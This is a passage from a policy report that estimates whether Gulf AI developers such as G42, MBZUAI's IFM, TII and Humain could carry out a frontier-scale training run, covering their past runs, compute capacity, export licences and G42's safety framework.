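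| K2-Horizon 32B (MBZUAI, 2026) | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6% | H200s, operator not named |

### Falcon: an early large run, then smaller models

TII, the Abu Dhabi government institute, carried out the Gulf's first very large training run in 2023. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) described it as the largest openly documented pre-training run at the time. TII rented up to 4,096 A100 chips from Amazon Web Services. The connections between the machines were slower than in a purpose-built cluster, so the team wrote its own software to spread the work across them. That is good evidence of the team's engineering skill, but Amazon owned and ran the hardware.

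TII's later models have been smaller. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 11 billion parameters that needed less than a tenth of Falcon-180B's computing. The largest model in the 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters, and a model of that size would have needed about 31 trillion tokens to match the computing used to train K2-V2.

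In October 2026 TII released Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026). Even if TII had trained it from scratch on as much text as the K2-Horizon models, the run would have taken about 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of Falcon-180B's. A small model makes sense here because text in the Emirati dialect is limited and the model is cheap to run. But its release is weak evidence of whether TII could now manage a training run many times larger than its 2023 run.

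### Jais: a joint project with an American chip company

MBZUAI, Inception (G42's AI applications company) and the chip maker Cerebras developed Jais, a family of Arabic and English models. Cerebras also supplied the hardware.

*Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) reports that the first Jais model was trained on 16 Cerebras CS-2 systems, each with one processor the size of a silicon wafer. The systems were part of Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that Cerebras built with G42. The second generation used up to 64 systems in Condor Galaxy 1 and its successor, Condor Galaxy 2, according to *Jais 2* (2026). G42 could use the machines for its own models, but they are in California and Cerebras operates them.

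The larger Jais 2 model is the same size as K2-V2 but took about a seventh of the computing to train, because it learned from far less text. The team wanted to use all of its 624 billion Arabic tokens and found that Arabic should make up about 28% of the mix, which limited the total to about 2.2 trillion tokens. A developer that prioritizes Arabic will face this limit however many chips it has. It can repeat the Arabic text, generate more with other models, or accept a model that learns mostly from English.

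Cerebras's design also makes large runs easier to manage. Each CS-2 processes its own share of the text while a separate memory unit stores the model and sends out its parameters layer by layer, so engineers don't have to split the model across thousands of chips. Going from one system to 64 made training nearly 64 times faster. But the Jais team also got less practice at coordinating thousands of GPUs, which it would have to do on the Nvidia clusters now under construction in Abu Dhabi.

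Inception, now called Inception 42, has released more Arabic models in 2026. In July Al Bayan reported the launch of Siraj, a model for businesses and other organizations. In October Inception and MBZUAI launched Jais 3. Al-Ittihad (2026) says it can understand spoken dialects, transcribe conversations and prepare presentations. These descriptions don't give enough information to estimate how much computing power was used to train either model.

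### K2: the largest runs

The settings in K2-V2's technical report imply that it was trained on 3,200 Nvidia H200s. Each training step used 1,200 passages of text, and each group of eight chips processed three, so there were 400 groups. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 2.2 MW, a tiny fraction of the power planned for a gigawatt-scale campus.

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed. At 40% of that speed, 3,200 H200s would finish K2-V2's pre-training in about seven weeks but would need two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Fewer than 1,300 GB300s could replace them, under 4% of the 35,000 that Washington allowed G42 to buy in November 2025. The institute has so far worked with a modest cluster, so its results with a large one remain unknown.

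IFM released K2-Horizon, a family of six models, on September 3, 2026. The next day, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data was still missing. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), followed in November and links to 21.6 terabytes of that data and to the training logs. Few developers publish this much, so the size of the K2 training runs is much easier to check than that of most models.

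The flagship 375-billion-parameter model took about half as much computing to train as the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, because the smaller model uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on more text. Neither training run was as large as K2-V2's.

The six pre-training and mid-training runs together used about 9.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1.5 times as many as K2-V2. IFM therefore had enough computing power to set a new Gulf record for a single run, but divided it among models for phones, laptops, workstations and servers. That is a reasonable choice for a research institute that wants to study how models change with size. It also means that the largest documented Gulf run has grown by only two-thirds since 2023.

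A run of this size needs close supervision. Sometimes the model's error suddenly jumps, and if it doesn't come back down, the team has to return to a saved copy and repeat the work. The logs show that the team went back past the latest saved copy 40 times while pre-training the 375-billion-parameter model. Near step 200,520, the software restarted from the same copy more than 40 times, and training got past the problem only when it restarted from an earlier one. The 32-billion-parameter run had to go back past the latest copy 13 times over a much longer schedule. The institute's engineers have learned to handle problems like these on their own, which is probably the best evidence that a Gulf developer could attempt a larger run.

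The models' parameters were trained from scratch, but some of their training data was generated by other models. For K2-V2, the team generated about 950 billion words of questions and answers with a small model from the French developer Mistral, and used other open models to write worked solutions to math problems. K2-Horizon's developers produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The models therefore owe something to developers abroad, although using synthetic data didn't make the training runs any smaller or easier to manage.

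### ALLaM and models built on someone else's base

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, developed ALLaM before Humain took it over. *ALLaM* (2024) reports results for four base models. The agency trained one, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch and built the other three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion, from Meta's Llama 2. The largest has as many parameters as K2-V2, but Meta did the original pre-training.

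*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) puts ALLaM's training data at more than 3 trillion tokens. If the model trained from scratch used all of it, the run took at least 1.3 × 10^23 operations, about a fiftieth of K2-V2's. The same survey lists Megatron-LM as the training infrastructure, but Megatron-LM is Nvidia software for dividing a model among chips, so we can't infer from it who owned the chips or where they were.

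MBZUAI and G42 also built K2 Think, their 2025 model for mathematical and scientific reasoning, on another developer's model. They started from Qwen2.5, by the Chinese company Alibaba, and not from K2-V2, despite the similar name. Humain similarly plans to use Nvidia's Nemotron models for its chatbot.

Only training runs from scratch are evidence that a local developer can keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and choose trillions of tokens of training text. Adapting someone else's model requires neither, though it is often the sensible choice. A ministry that wants a good Arabic assistant gains little from paying to teach a model English grammar again.

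### Where the machines were

American companies ran the machines that trained Falcon-180B and both generations of Jais. The Jais machines were in the United States. Amazon controlled the chips used for Falcon, which could have been in any of the many countries where AWS has data centers, including the UAE since 2022.

It is harder to tell where the K2 models were trained, and on whose machines. The infrastructure sections of both technical reports describe the servers down to the processor model but don't name a site or an operator. The cluster for K2-Horizon was shared with other work. The team copied its saved models to Amazon's storage service and published its logs through a service belonging to CoreWeave, an American cloud company, but a developer can use both services from anywhere, so they don't show where the chips were.

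Some circumstantial evidence suggests that K2-V2's chips were outside the UAE. In December 2025, the month of the model's technical report, Khaldoon Al Mubarak put the number of chips in the UAE at a "couple of thousand". Even if he left out Microsoft's chips, he would have been unlikely to overlook 3,200 H200s held by an Emirati university. The university would also have needed a US licence to import them. However, G42 had some licensed chips, and the institute could have rented chips in the UAE from G42 or Microsoft.

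No large run in the table is known to have used machines that a Gulf company operated in the Gulf. These developers had little local capacity and rented or shared machines elsewhere. Falcon and Jais show that a Gulf developer can train models without chips in the Gulf if it can pay for computing abroad. Local chips would still free developers from depending on a foreign cloud company, and might let them train on data that has to stay in the country.

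Where a model is trained also affects oversight. US officials can reach the machines directly when G42 trains a model in California, but for a run in Abu Dhabi they would depend on whatever access and reporting G42 had agreed to. Moving training home would give Gulf developers more independence, which is one of the things they want and part of what worries the US government.

### The teams and what they say they want

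The largest runs came from IFM, an institute that, according to Cornelißen, was founded in May 2025 and works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The offices abroad make it easier to hire people who don't want to move to the Gulf. Some of the experience behind a "local" model may therefore be in California or France, although the technical reports don't break down the work by office.

Lists of authors are only a rough guide to the size of the other teams, because they can include managers and leave out the people who keep the machines running. The Falcon2-11B report has 17 authors, all at TII. The first Jais paper has 32, including Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras. More than 400 experts and 160 government organizations helped assemble the data for ALLaM, but most presumably did not work on the training run. A small team can train a model of Falcon2's size, but it might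 not be able to prepare the data, run the experiments and monitor the machines for a run hundreds of times larger.

The developers use the word "frontier" freely. *K2-Horizon* calls its models a "frontier fleet", but it mostly compares them with other open models, and its largest training run used less than 5% of 10^26 operations. The Saudi authority planned to keep adapting open models and also to create new architectures of its own, which could be for models of any size.

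G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has instead signaled a focus on selling AI services. In none of these statements does a Gulf developer commit to a training run of 10^26 operations, though a developer could prepare for one without announcing it.

### What G42's safety framework would require

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025 to meet commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. It developed the framework with SaferAI and METR, two organizations that work on AI risk. The framework applies stricter rules based on what a model can do, so a smaller model could trigger them, and a very large training run would not automatically do so. G42's summary of the framework doesn't mention 10^26 operations as a trigger.

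G42 would have to test a model throughout its development for two dangerous capabilities: helping someone develop biological weapons and enabling automated cyberattacks. It may later add tests for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. If a model crosses a threshold, G42 would have to apply stronger safeguards, which have four levels for deployment and four for security.

| Level | Deployment | Security |
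|---|---|---|
| 1 | basic safeguards | none beyond the basics; open release is possible |
| 2 | real-time monitoring and filtering of prompts | access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | adversarial testing and gradual release | encryption, with several people needed to approve access |
| 4 | maximum safeguards | maximum security |

Security is the more important half for a training run, because someone could steal a model before G42 released it. The full framework requires G42 to pause development of a model if it cannot reach the security level the model needs. That is a serious commitment if G42 keeps it, which would also depend on whoever runs the machines. In its own data center, G42 could encrypt the model and restrict access itself, but on a cluster like Condor Galaxy it would need Cerebras to do much of this.

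A governance board oversees all this. Finance Middle East reports that the board's leaders include Andrew Jackson, G42's chief responsible AI officer, and Alexander Trafton, its head of technology risk. Because both work for G42, the board can give informed advice but is not independent of the people who would want a training run to go ahead. The planned internal audits, annual external reviews and public transparency reports partly address this. G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases, the last starting after 12 months. On that schedule, the final phase began around February 2026, and the first annual review should already have taken place.

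The framework is voluntary, and it covers only G42. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists G42 among twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. TII made the same promise in Seoul but is not on the list. Humain and MBZUAI are also absent, though MBZUAI, which has carried out the largest runs, is a university rather than a company. Its K2-Horizon report does include safety tests for ordinary conversations and for tasks in which the model acts on its own.

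The two Abu Dhabi developers, G42 and IFM, could treat the same model very differently. G42's framework rules out open release once a model needs more than the lowest level of security. IFM lets anyone download its finished models, along with versions saved at every stage of training. If a model released this way turned out to be dangerous, IFM couldn't take back the downloaded copies.

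## Whether the local share is enough for a frontier-scale training run

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Because of his position, the figure is much better evidence than outsiders' estimates. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records and that Kaplan attributes the low figure to rapid progress in algorithms.

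The count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But the claim covers only "most" models, and Anthropic's largest are probably exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guesses that Anthropic's largest current models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that the next will take 1.5 × 10^27. If that is right, a run of 10^26 operations could produce a strong 2026 model but would use only about a third as much computation as the largest current ones.

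### How long a run would take

The length of a run follows from one formula:

operations = chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed is a chip's rated peak in operations per second, and utilization is the share of that peak that goes into useful training work. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 GB300s at 360 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or 5 × 10^15 per GPU. That rating assumes half the numbers in each calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. Ordinary training can't rely on this, so the usable peak is half the rating, or 2.5 × 10^15 per GPU.

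At 40% utilization, the 35,000 GPUs that the US government approved for G42 (and the same number for Humain) would need:

10^26 ÷ (35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

The 34 MW that Humain has kept for its own cloud would take about 105 days to finish the training run if we count it as 11,000 Blackwells. This slightly overestimates the time, because half of its roughly 12,000 GPUs would be faster Rubins. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would take 12 days with 100,000 chips, or 18 days with 65,000 if cooling and other overhead use more than a third of the power.

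Recent measurements suggest that 40% is optimistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on B300s, and 18% after counting the slow periods that follow each restart. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes models that generate images and video, gives 23% for a smaller model on 1,024 GB200s and 30% for a larger one on 2,048. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a GB300 sustained 1,233 trillion operations per second, or 49% of its 16-bit peak, but this was a benchmark in which the engineers forced the model to divide its work evenly among its experts. In a real run, some experts get more work than others, and the rest of the machine has to wait for the busiest ones.

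The next table uses the speeds that these teams achieved to estimate how many days 10^26 operations would take.

| Achieved speed per GPU, in trillion operations a second | 11,000 GPUs | 35,000 GPUs | 65,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 (Beam, with restarts) | 260 days | 82 days | 44 days | 29 days |
| 673 (larger Cosmos 3 model) | 156 days | 49 days | 26 days | 17 days |
| 1,000 (40% of the 16-bit peak) | 105 days | 33 days | 18 days | 12 days |
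| 1,233 (Megatron Core benchmark) | 85 days | 27 days | 14 days | 9 days |

The percentage of peak also depends on the number format. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones, a GB300's usable peak doubles to 5 × 10^15 operations per second. The Megatron Core speed is then only 25% of the peak, although the chip is doing the same amount of work. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by always using the 16-bit peak, even for runs that do part of their arithmetic in 8 bits. A team that reached 40% of the 8-bit peak could finish in under 17 days with 35,000 GPUs, but none of the measurements above comes close to that.

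Reinforcement learning would make the run take longer, because the model spends much of this stage generating answers, which leaves the chips' arithmetic units idle more often. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining on an older Nvidia chip and much less for reinforcement learning. If a quarter of the 10^26 operations ran at 10% utilization and the rest at 40%, 35,000 GPUs would need 58 days, compared with 33 if all of them ran at 40%.

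A larger training compute target would matter more than any of this. At Nesov's figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the 35,000 GPUs would need 99 days at 40% utilization, which is still manageable. At 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, they would need 16 months, and the model would probably be out of date before its release.

G42's allowance is big enough for one run of 10^26 operations, even at the slowest measured speed. Humain's 34 MW is marginal because the same run would take most of a year, and no company would want to spend that long on a single run that might fail.

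### The computing around the final run

A laboratory does a lot of computing before the final run that produces a finished model. It tests ideas on small models, generates synthetic training text, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs, including reinforcement learning, with spending on all research and development (R&D) computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated OpenAI's figures and took the Chinese companies' R&D totals from stock-market filings.

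| Company | R&D computing in about a year | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. But for a developer with a fixed number of chips, spending is the more useful measure because it roughly tracks how long the chips are occupied.

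If a 33-day final run accounted for 22.6% of a project's computing time, the project would occupy all 35,000 GPUs for about five months. At OpenAI's 9.6%, it would take more than 11 months. G42 could barely develop one such model a year if it used its entire allowance for that. Humain, with 34 MW, would need between 15 months and three years.

A developer's final training run can shrink while it spends more on computing for research. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's R&D computing budget was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

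Laboratories also need computing capacity to serve their users. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

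None of these companies has published a full breakdown of its R&D computing into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has come closest, proposing compute allocation as a public measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and giving a snapshot for one week in July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) puts safety work at about 6% of R&D computing that week and AI-led research at about 12%. The share used by AI-led research is likely to grow as AI systems do more of the work, which would give laboratories with spare chips another advantage.

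### The local share next to a leading laboratory

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The next table compares those estimates with the Gulf figures. The 35,000 GB300s equal about 88,000 H100-equivalents.

| Developer or site | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's 34 MW, as 11,000 Blackwells | 27,500 | 1.6% |
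| 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 | 5% |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 253,000 | 15% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 35% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 57% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 68% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 91% |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 100% |

The laboratory estimate for OpenAI is uncertain by about a quarter in either direction, and the one for Google DeepMind by more. Both are also a year old, while most of the Gulf capacity is still to come. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The gap is therefore almost certainly wider than the table shows.

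G42's allowance looks quite large compared with other companies' computing. The 35,000 GB300s it could have are equivalent to 88,000 H100s. OpenAI had slightly more, the equivalent of 103,000 H100s, at the end of 2023, after it had released GPT-4. Renting 88,000 H100-class chips for a year would cost $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion at the hourly rate of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip that Denain and Wu assume. That is at least five times what MiniMax or Z.ai spent on R&D computing.

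### One cluster or several linked sites

A training run needs all its chips to work together. In the usual method, each group of chips processes its own batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then average their results, update the model and start the next step. If the connections between groups are slow, expensive chips sit idle until the average is ready.

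In a country the size of the UAE, bandwidth between data centers is a bigger problem than distance. A signal takes only about 2.5 milliseconds to travel 250 km through a cable and back. But training a model with 400 billion parameters produces about 800 gigabytes of corrections at each step, at two bytes per parameter. A link that carries a terabit per second would need more than six seconds to send them, while a step on 35,000 GPUs might take only a few seconds. Engineers can compress the corrections, or send some of them while the chips are still calculating, but they would also want several such links.

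Google said in its 2023 technical report on Gemini that it had trained the largest version, a frontier model, across several data centers, using its own network to keep them synchronized. A developer without such a network could let each site train for longer between exchanges of results. Google DeepMind researchers tried this in *DiLoCo* (2023), with groups of chips that exchanged results only once every few hundred steps, and matched the usual method with about 500 times less communication. But those models had at most 400 million parameters. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained across three continents in 2024, had 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of a frontier-scale run.

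G42 may not need to train across several sites, because 35,000 GB300s would fit into one 100 MW building at the Abu Dhabi campus. But G42 has not said where its chips are, and the first buildings on the campus are for a cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. If the UAE spreads the rest of the campus over several sites to protect it from Iranian attacks, later local capacity could be split between them. If that capacity stayed on one site, frequent backups elsewhere would protect the model from an attack, but not the chips.

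Humain's 34 MW will arrive in two phases, one with Blackwell chips and the other with Rubins. If both halves get equal amounts of work in a training run, the faster Rubins will sit idle until the Blackwells finish. Humain's engineers could give the Rubins more text to process, or use the Rubins for the final run and the Blackwells for everything else. The second option is simpler, but it would leave only about 6,000 chips for the final run.

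### Chips that nobody else is using

G42 tied its 35,000 chips most closely to Stargate UAE, and ministries and companies already rent Humain's cloud. A training run would have to displace those customers or use chips that the developer had reserved for training. Neither company has announced such a reserve.

At the revenue per megawatt that Humain and Together AI project, keeping back the chips in a 100 MW building for a 33-day training run would cost up to $180 million in lost revenue. Keeping them back for research all year would cost up to $2 billion.

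A government can decide to bear that cost. MGX had raised $49 billion by mid-2026, and a state that regards a national model as a strategic asset might not require a commercial return. G42 could also buy extra chips, because the July 2026 rule doesn't limit how many it can buy for its own use. The main uncertainty is whether Abu Dhabi wants a frontier-scale model enough to reserve the chips for it, since statements by G42's chief executive suggest that the company plans to sell inference.

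Local developers could also rent chips abroad, as the developers of Falcon and Jais did. Renting enough H100-class chips for 10^26 operations would cost about $120 million to $560 million, using Denain and Wu's range of prices and utilization rates. The developer wouldn't have to import anything, but would have to find a cloud company with tens of thousands of chips to spare and accept its conditions.

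### Permission that lasts

G42's licence-free access expires in April 2027, but this should not be a major obstacle to a single training run, because G42 can keep using the chips it has already imported. A run of one to three months could also finish before the deadline if the chips are already installed.

Staying near the frontier would require new chips every year or two, and the US government could cut off the supply at any time. A developer that expects to lose access after one generation has less reason to build a large research team. Humain needs a licence for each new order, and TII and MBZUAI would probably have to ask BIS before reserving a large cluster, so only G42 can currently start a large training run without first seeking permission.

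Washington could also attach new conditions to training itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits on their models, based partly on how well the models predict text, and cross each limit only when they can monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan, who responded to the proposal, wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight and would rather not rely on a single measure. If American laboratories accepted such limits, they would have a strong interest in stopping a foreign competitor from ignoring them while training on American chips, and export licences would be an obvious way to do that.

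### Staff and unpublished methods

Gulf developers have more relevant experience than the size of their past runs suggests. Nesov guesses that Opus 4, a recent large Anthropic model, has about 450 billion active parameters and was trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter. That comes to 27 trillion tokens and, by the formula from the previous section, about 7 × 10^25 operations. IFM has trained a model on 23.8 trillion tokens, and TII has trained one with 180 billion active parameters. Training a model of TII's size on as many tokens as IFM used would take only about a quarter of 10^26 operations, but it would involve nearly as many tokens as Nesov's estimate and 40% as many active parameters.

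The number of chips would be a bigger jump, from the roughly 3,200 GPUs IFM used to train K2-V2 to 35,000, or 11 times as many. Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows, because any chip, cable or power supply can stop the whole run. In the run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, recovery after restarts cut average utilization from 21% to 18%, which made the run about a sixth longer. IFM's engineers have recovered from dozens of failures, but they have not shown that they can do it at this scale. They could practice on 10,000 chips first, which would add a few months.

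Abu Dhabi can also afford to hire researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At that salary, 300 of them would cost $105 million a year, less than a tenth of the price of 35,000 chips. Senior researchers cost far more, and many want to work where the best colleagues and the most computing already are. IFM's offices abroad help it recruit, although its researchers there can easily leave for a competitor.

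Training methods are harder to buy than staff. Anthropic could train its models with so few operations because it had improved its algorithms, most of which it doesn't publish. A Gulf developer that spent 10^26 operations using public methods would probably get a weaker model. It's unclear how much weaker, but Nesov estimates that techniques that became available in 2026 have about the same effect as tripling the computing. If so, a developer without them would need about 3 × 10^26 operations to match a laboratory that used them with 10^26.

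There is some evidence that these private methods are improving quickly. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs may explain part of the faster decline, and Radar Digital notes that improvement in the models' measured capabilities did not speed up as much.

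Reinforcement learning is an even clearer example. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model, yet o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A developer could therefore complete an excellent pretraining run and still end up well behind because it didn't know how to train the model further.

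Some of this knowledge does spread. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. In both cases, it helped to know that such a system could be built.

A developer can also train on a stronger model's answers, a practice usually called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this can reduce the computing needed several-fold. Distillation doesn't need much text, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. The smaller the model, the less of that ability it retains. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled 32-billion-parameter model 62.1%, and a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter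 model 33.8%.

Distillation is riskier for G42 than for a Chinese company. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, and MiniMax carried on. The same accusation against G42 could affect its access to chips, because US officials are still deciding how far to trust the company. G42 could use openly available models instead, as it did with Qwen for K2 Think, but these are usually behind the best closed ones.

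### The case that it is within reach, and the case against

One argument that a Gulf developer could complete a frontier-scale training run is that a run now requires relatively little computing capacity. One hundred megawatts of current chips can perform 10^26 operations in one to three months, and G42 has permission to buy that many chips. A developer that follows others can also skip many failed experiments, which may be why MiniMax could put more than a fifth of its R&D computing into final runs. But Z.ai, which also follows others, put in only an eighth, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

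backslashN worries about what small frontier runs mean for international agreements. Some proposals for slowing AI development would monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and this becomes much harder as the necessary cluster shrinks. On that view, the 35,000 chips in Abu Dhabi already deserve the attention that officials have been saving for gigawatt campuses. Nesov's reply is that it depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities need, which could still be well above 10^26 operations.

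The argument that the local share is too small starts from total research computing. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, concludes that a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' computing probably can't make up the difference. It would have to find new ideas faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Copying the leaders' ideas would help, but the leaders can copy ideas too, and they would have three more months to move ahead while the laboratory completed a three-month training run.

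G42 would be in roughly that position. If OpenAI still spends about half its computing on R&D, G42's 88,000 H100-equivalents are a tenth of what OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress in AI software depends on both research labor and computing:

progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D computing)^0.45

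With the same research staff as OpenAI and a tenth of the computing power, G42 would progress about 36% as fast. With a tenth of the staff as well, it would progress 10% as fast. The exponents are one person's estimate, and the formula leaves out anything G42 could learn from others, but it still suggests that G42 could not match OpenAI's pace by hiring alone.

The first case is mostly about the size of a run and the second is about the quality of the model, so they conflict less than they appear to. The evidence for the first is strong for G42. It could complete a run of 10^26 operations in one building in a few months if it kept tenants out, and IFM has demonstrated most of the necessary engineering on a smaller scale. Humain would need either more chips than it has reserved for itself or a long time.

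The second case is also fairly strong. Kaplan's figure is low because of methods that Gulf developers mostly don't have, and Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Distillation might reduce a tenfold disadvantage to two- or threefold, which could be enough to train a model about a generation behind the best. Matching the best models is unlikely unless the leading laboratories slow down or G42 gets far more computing for its own research.
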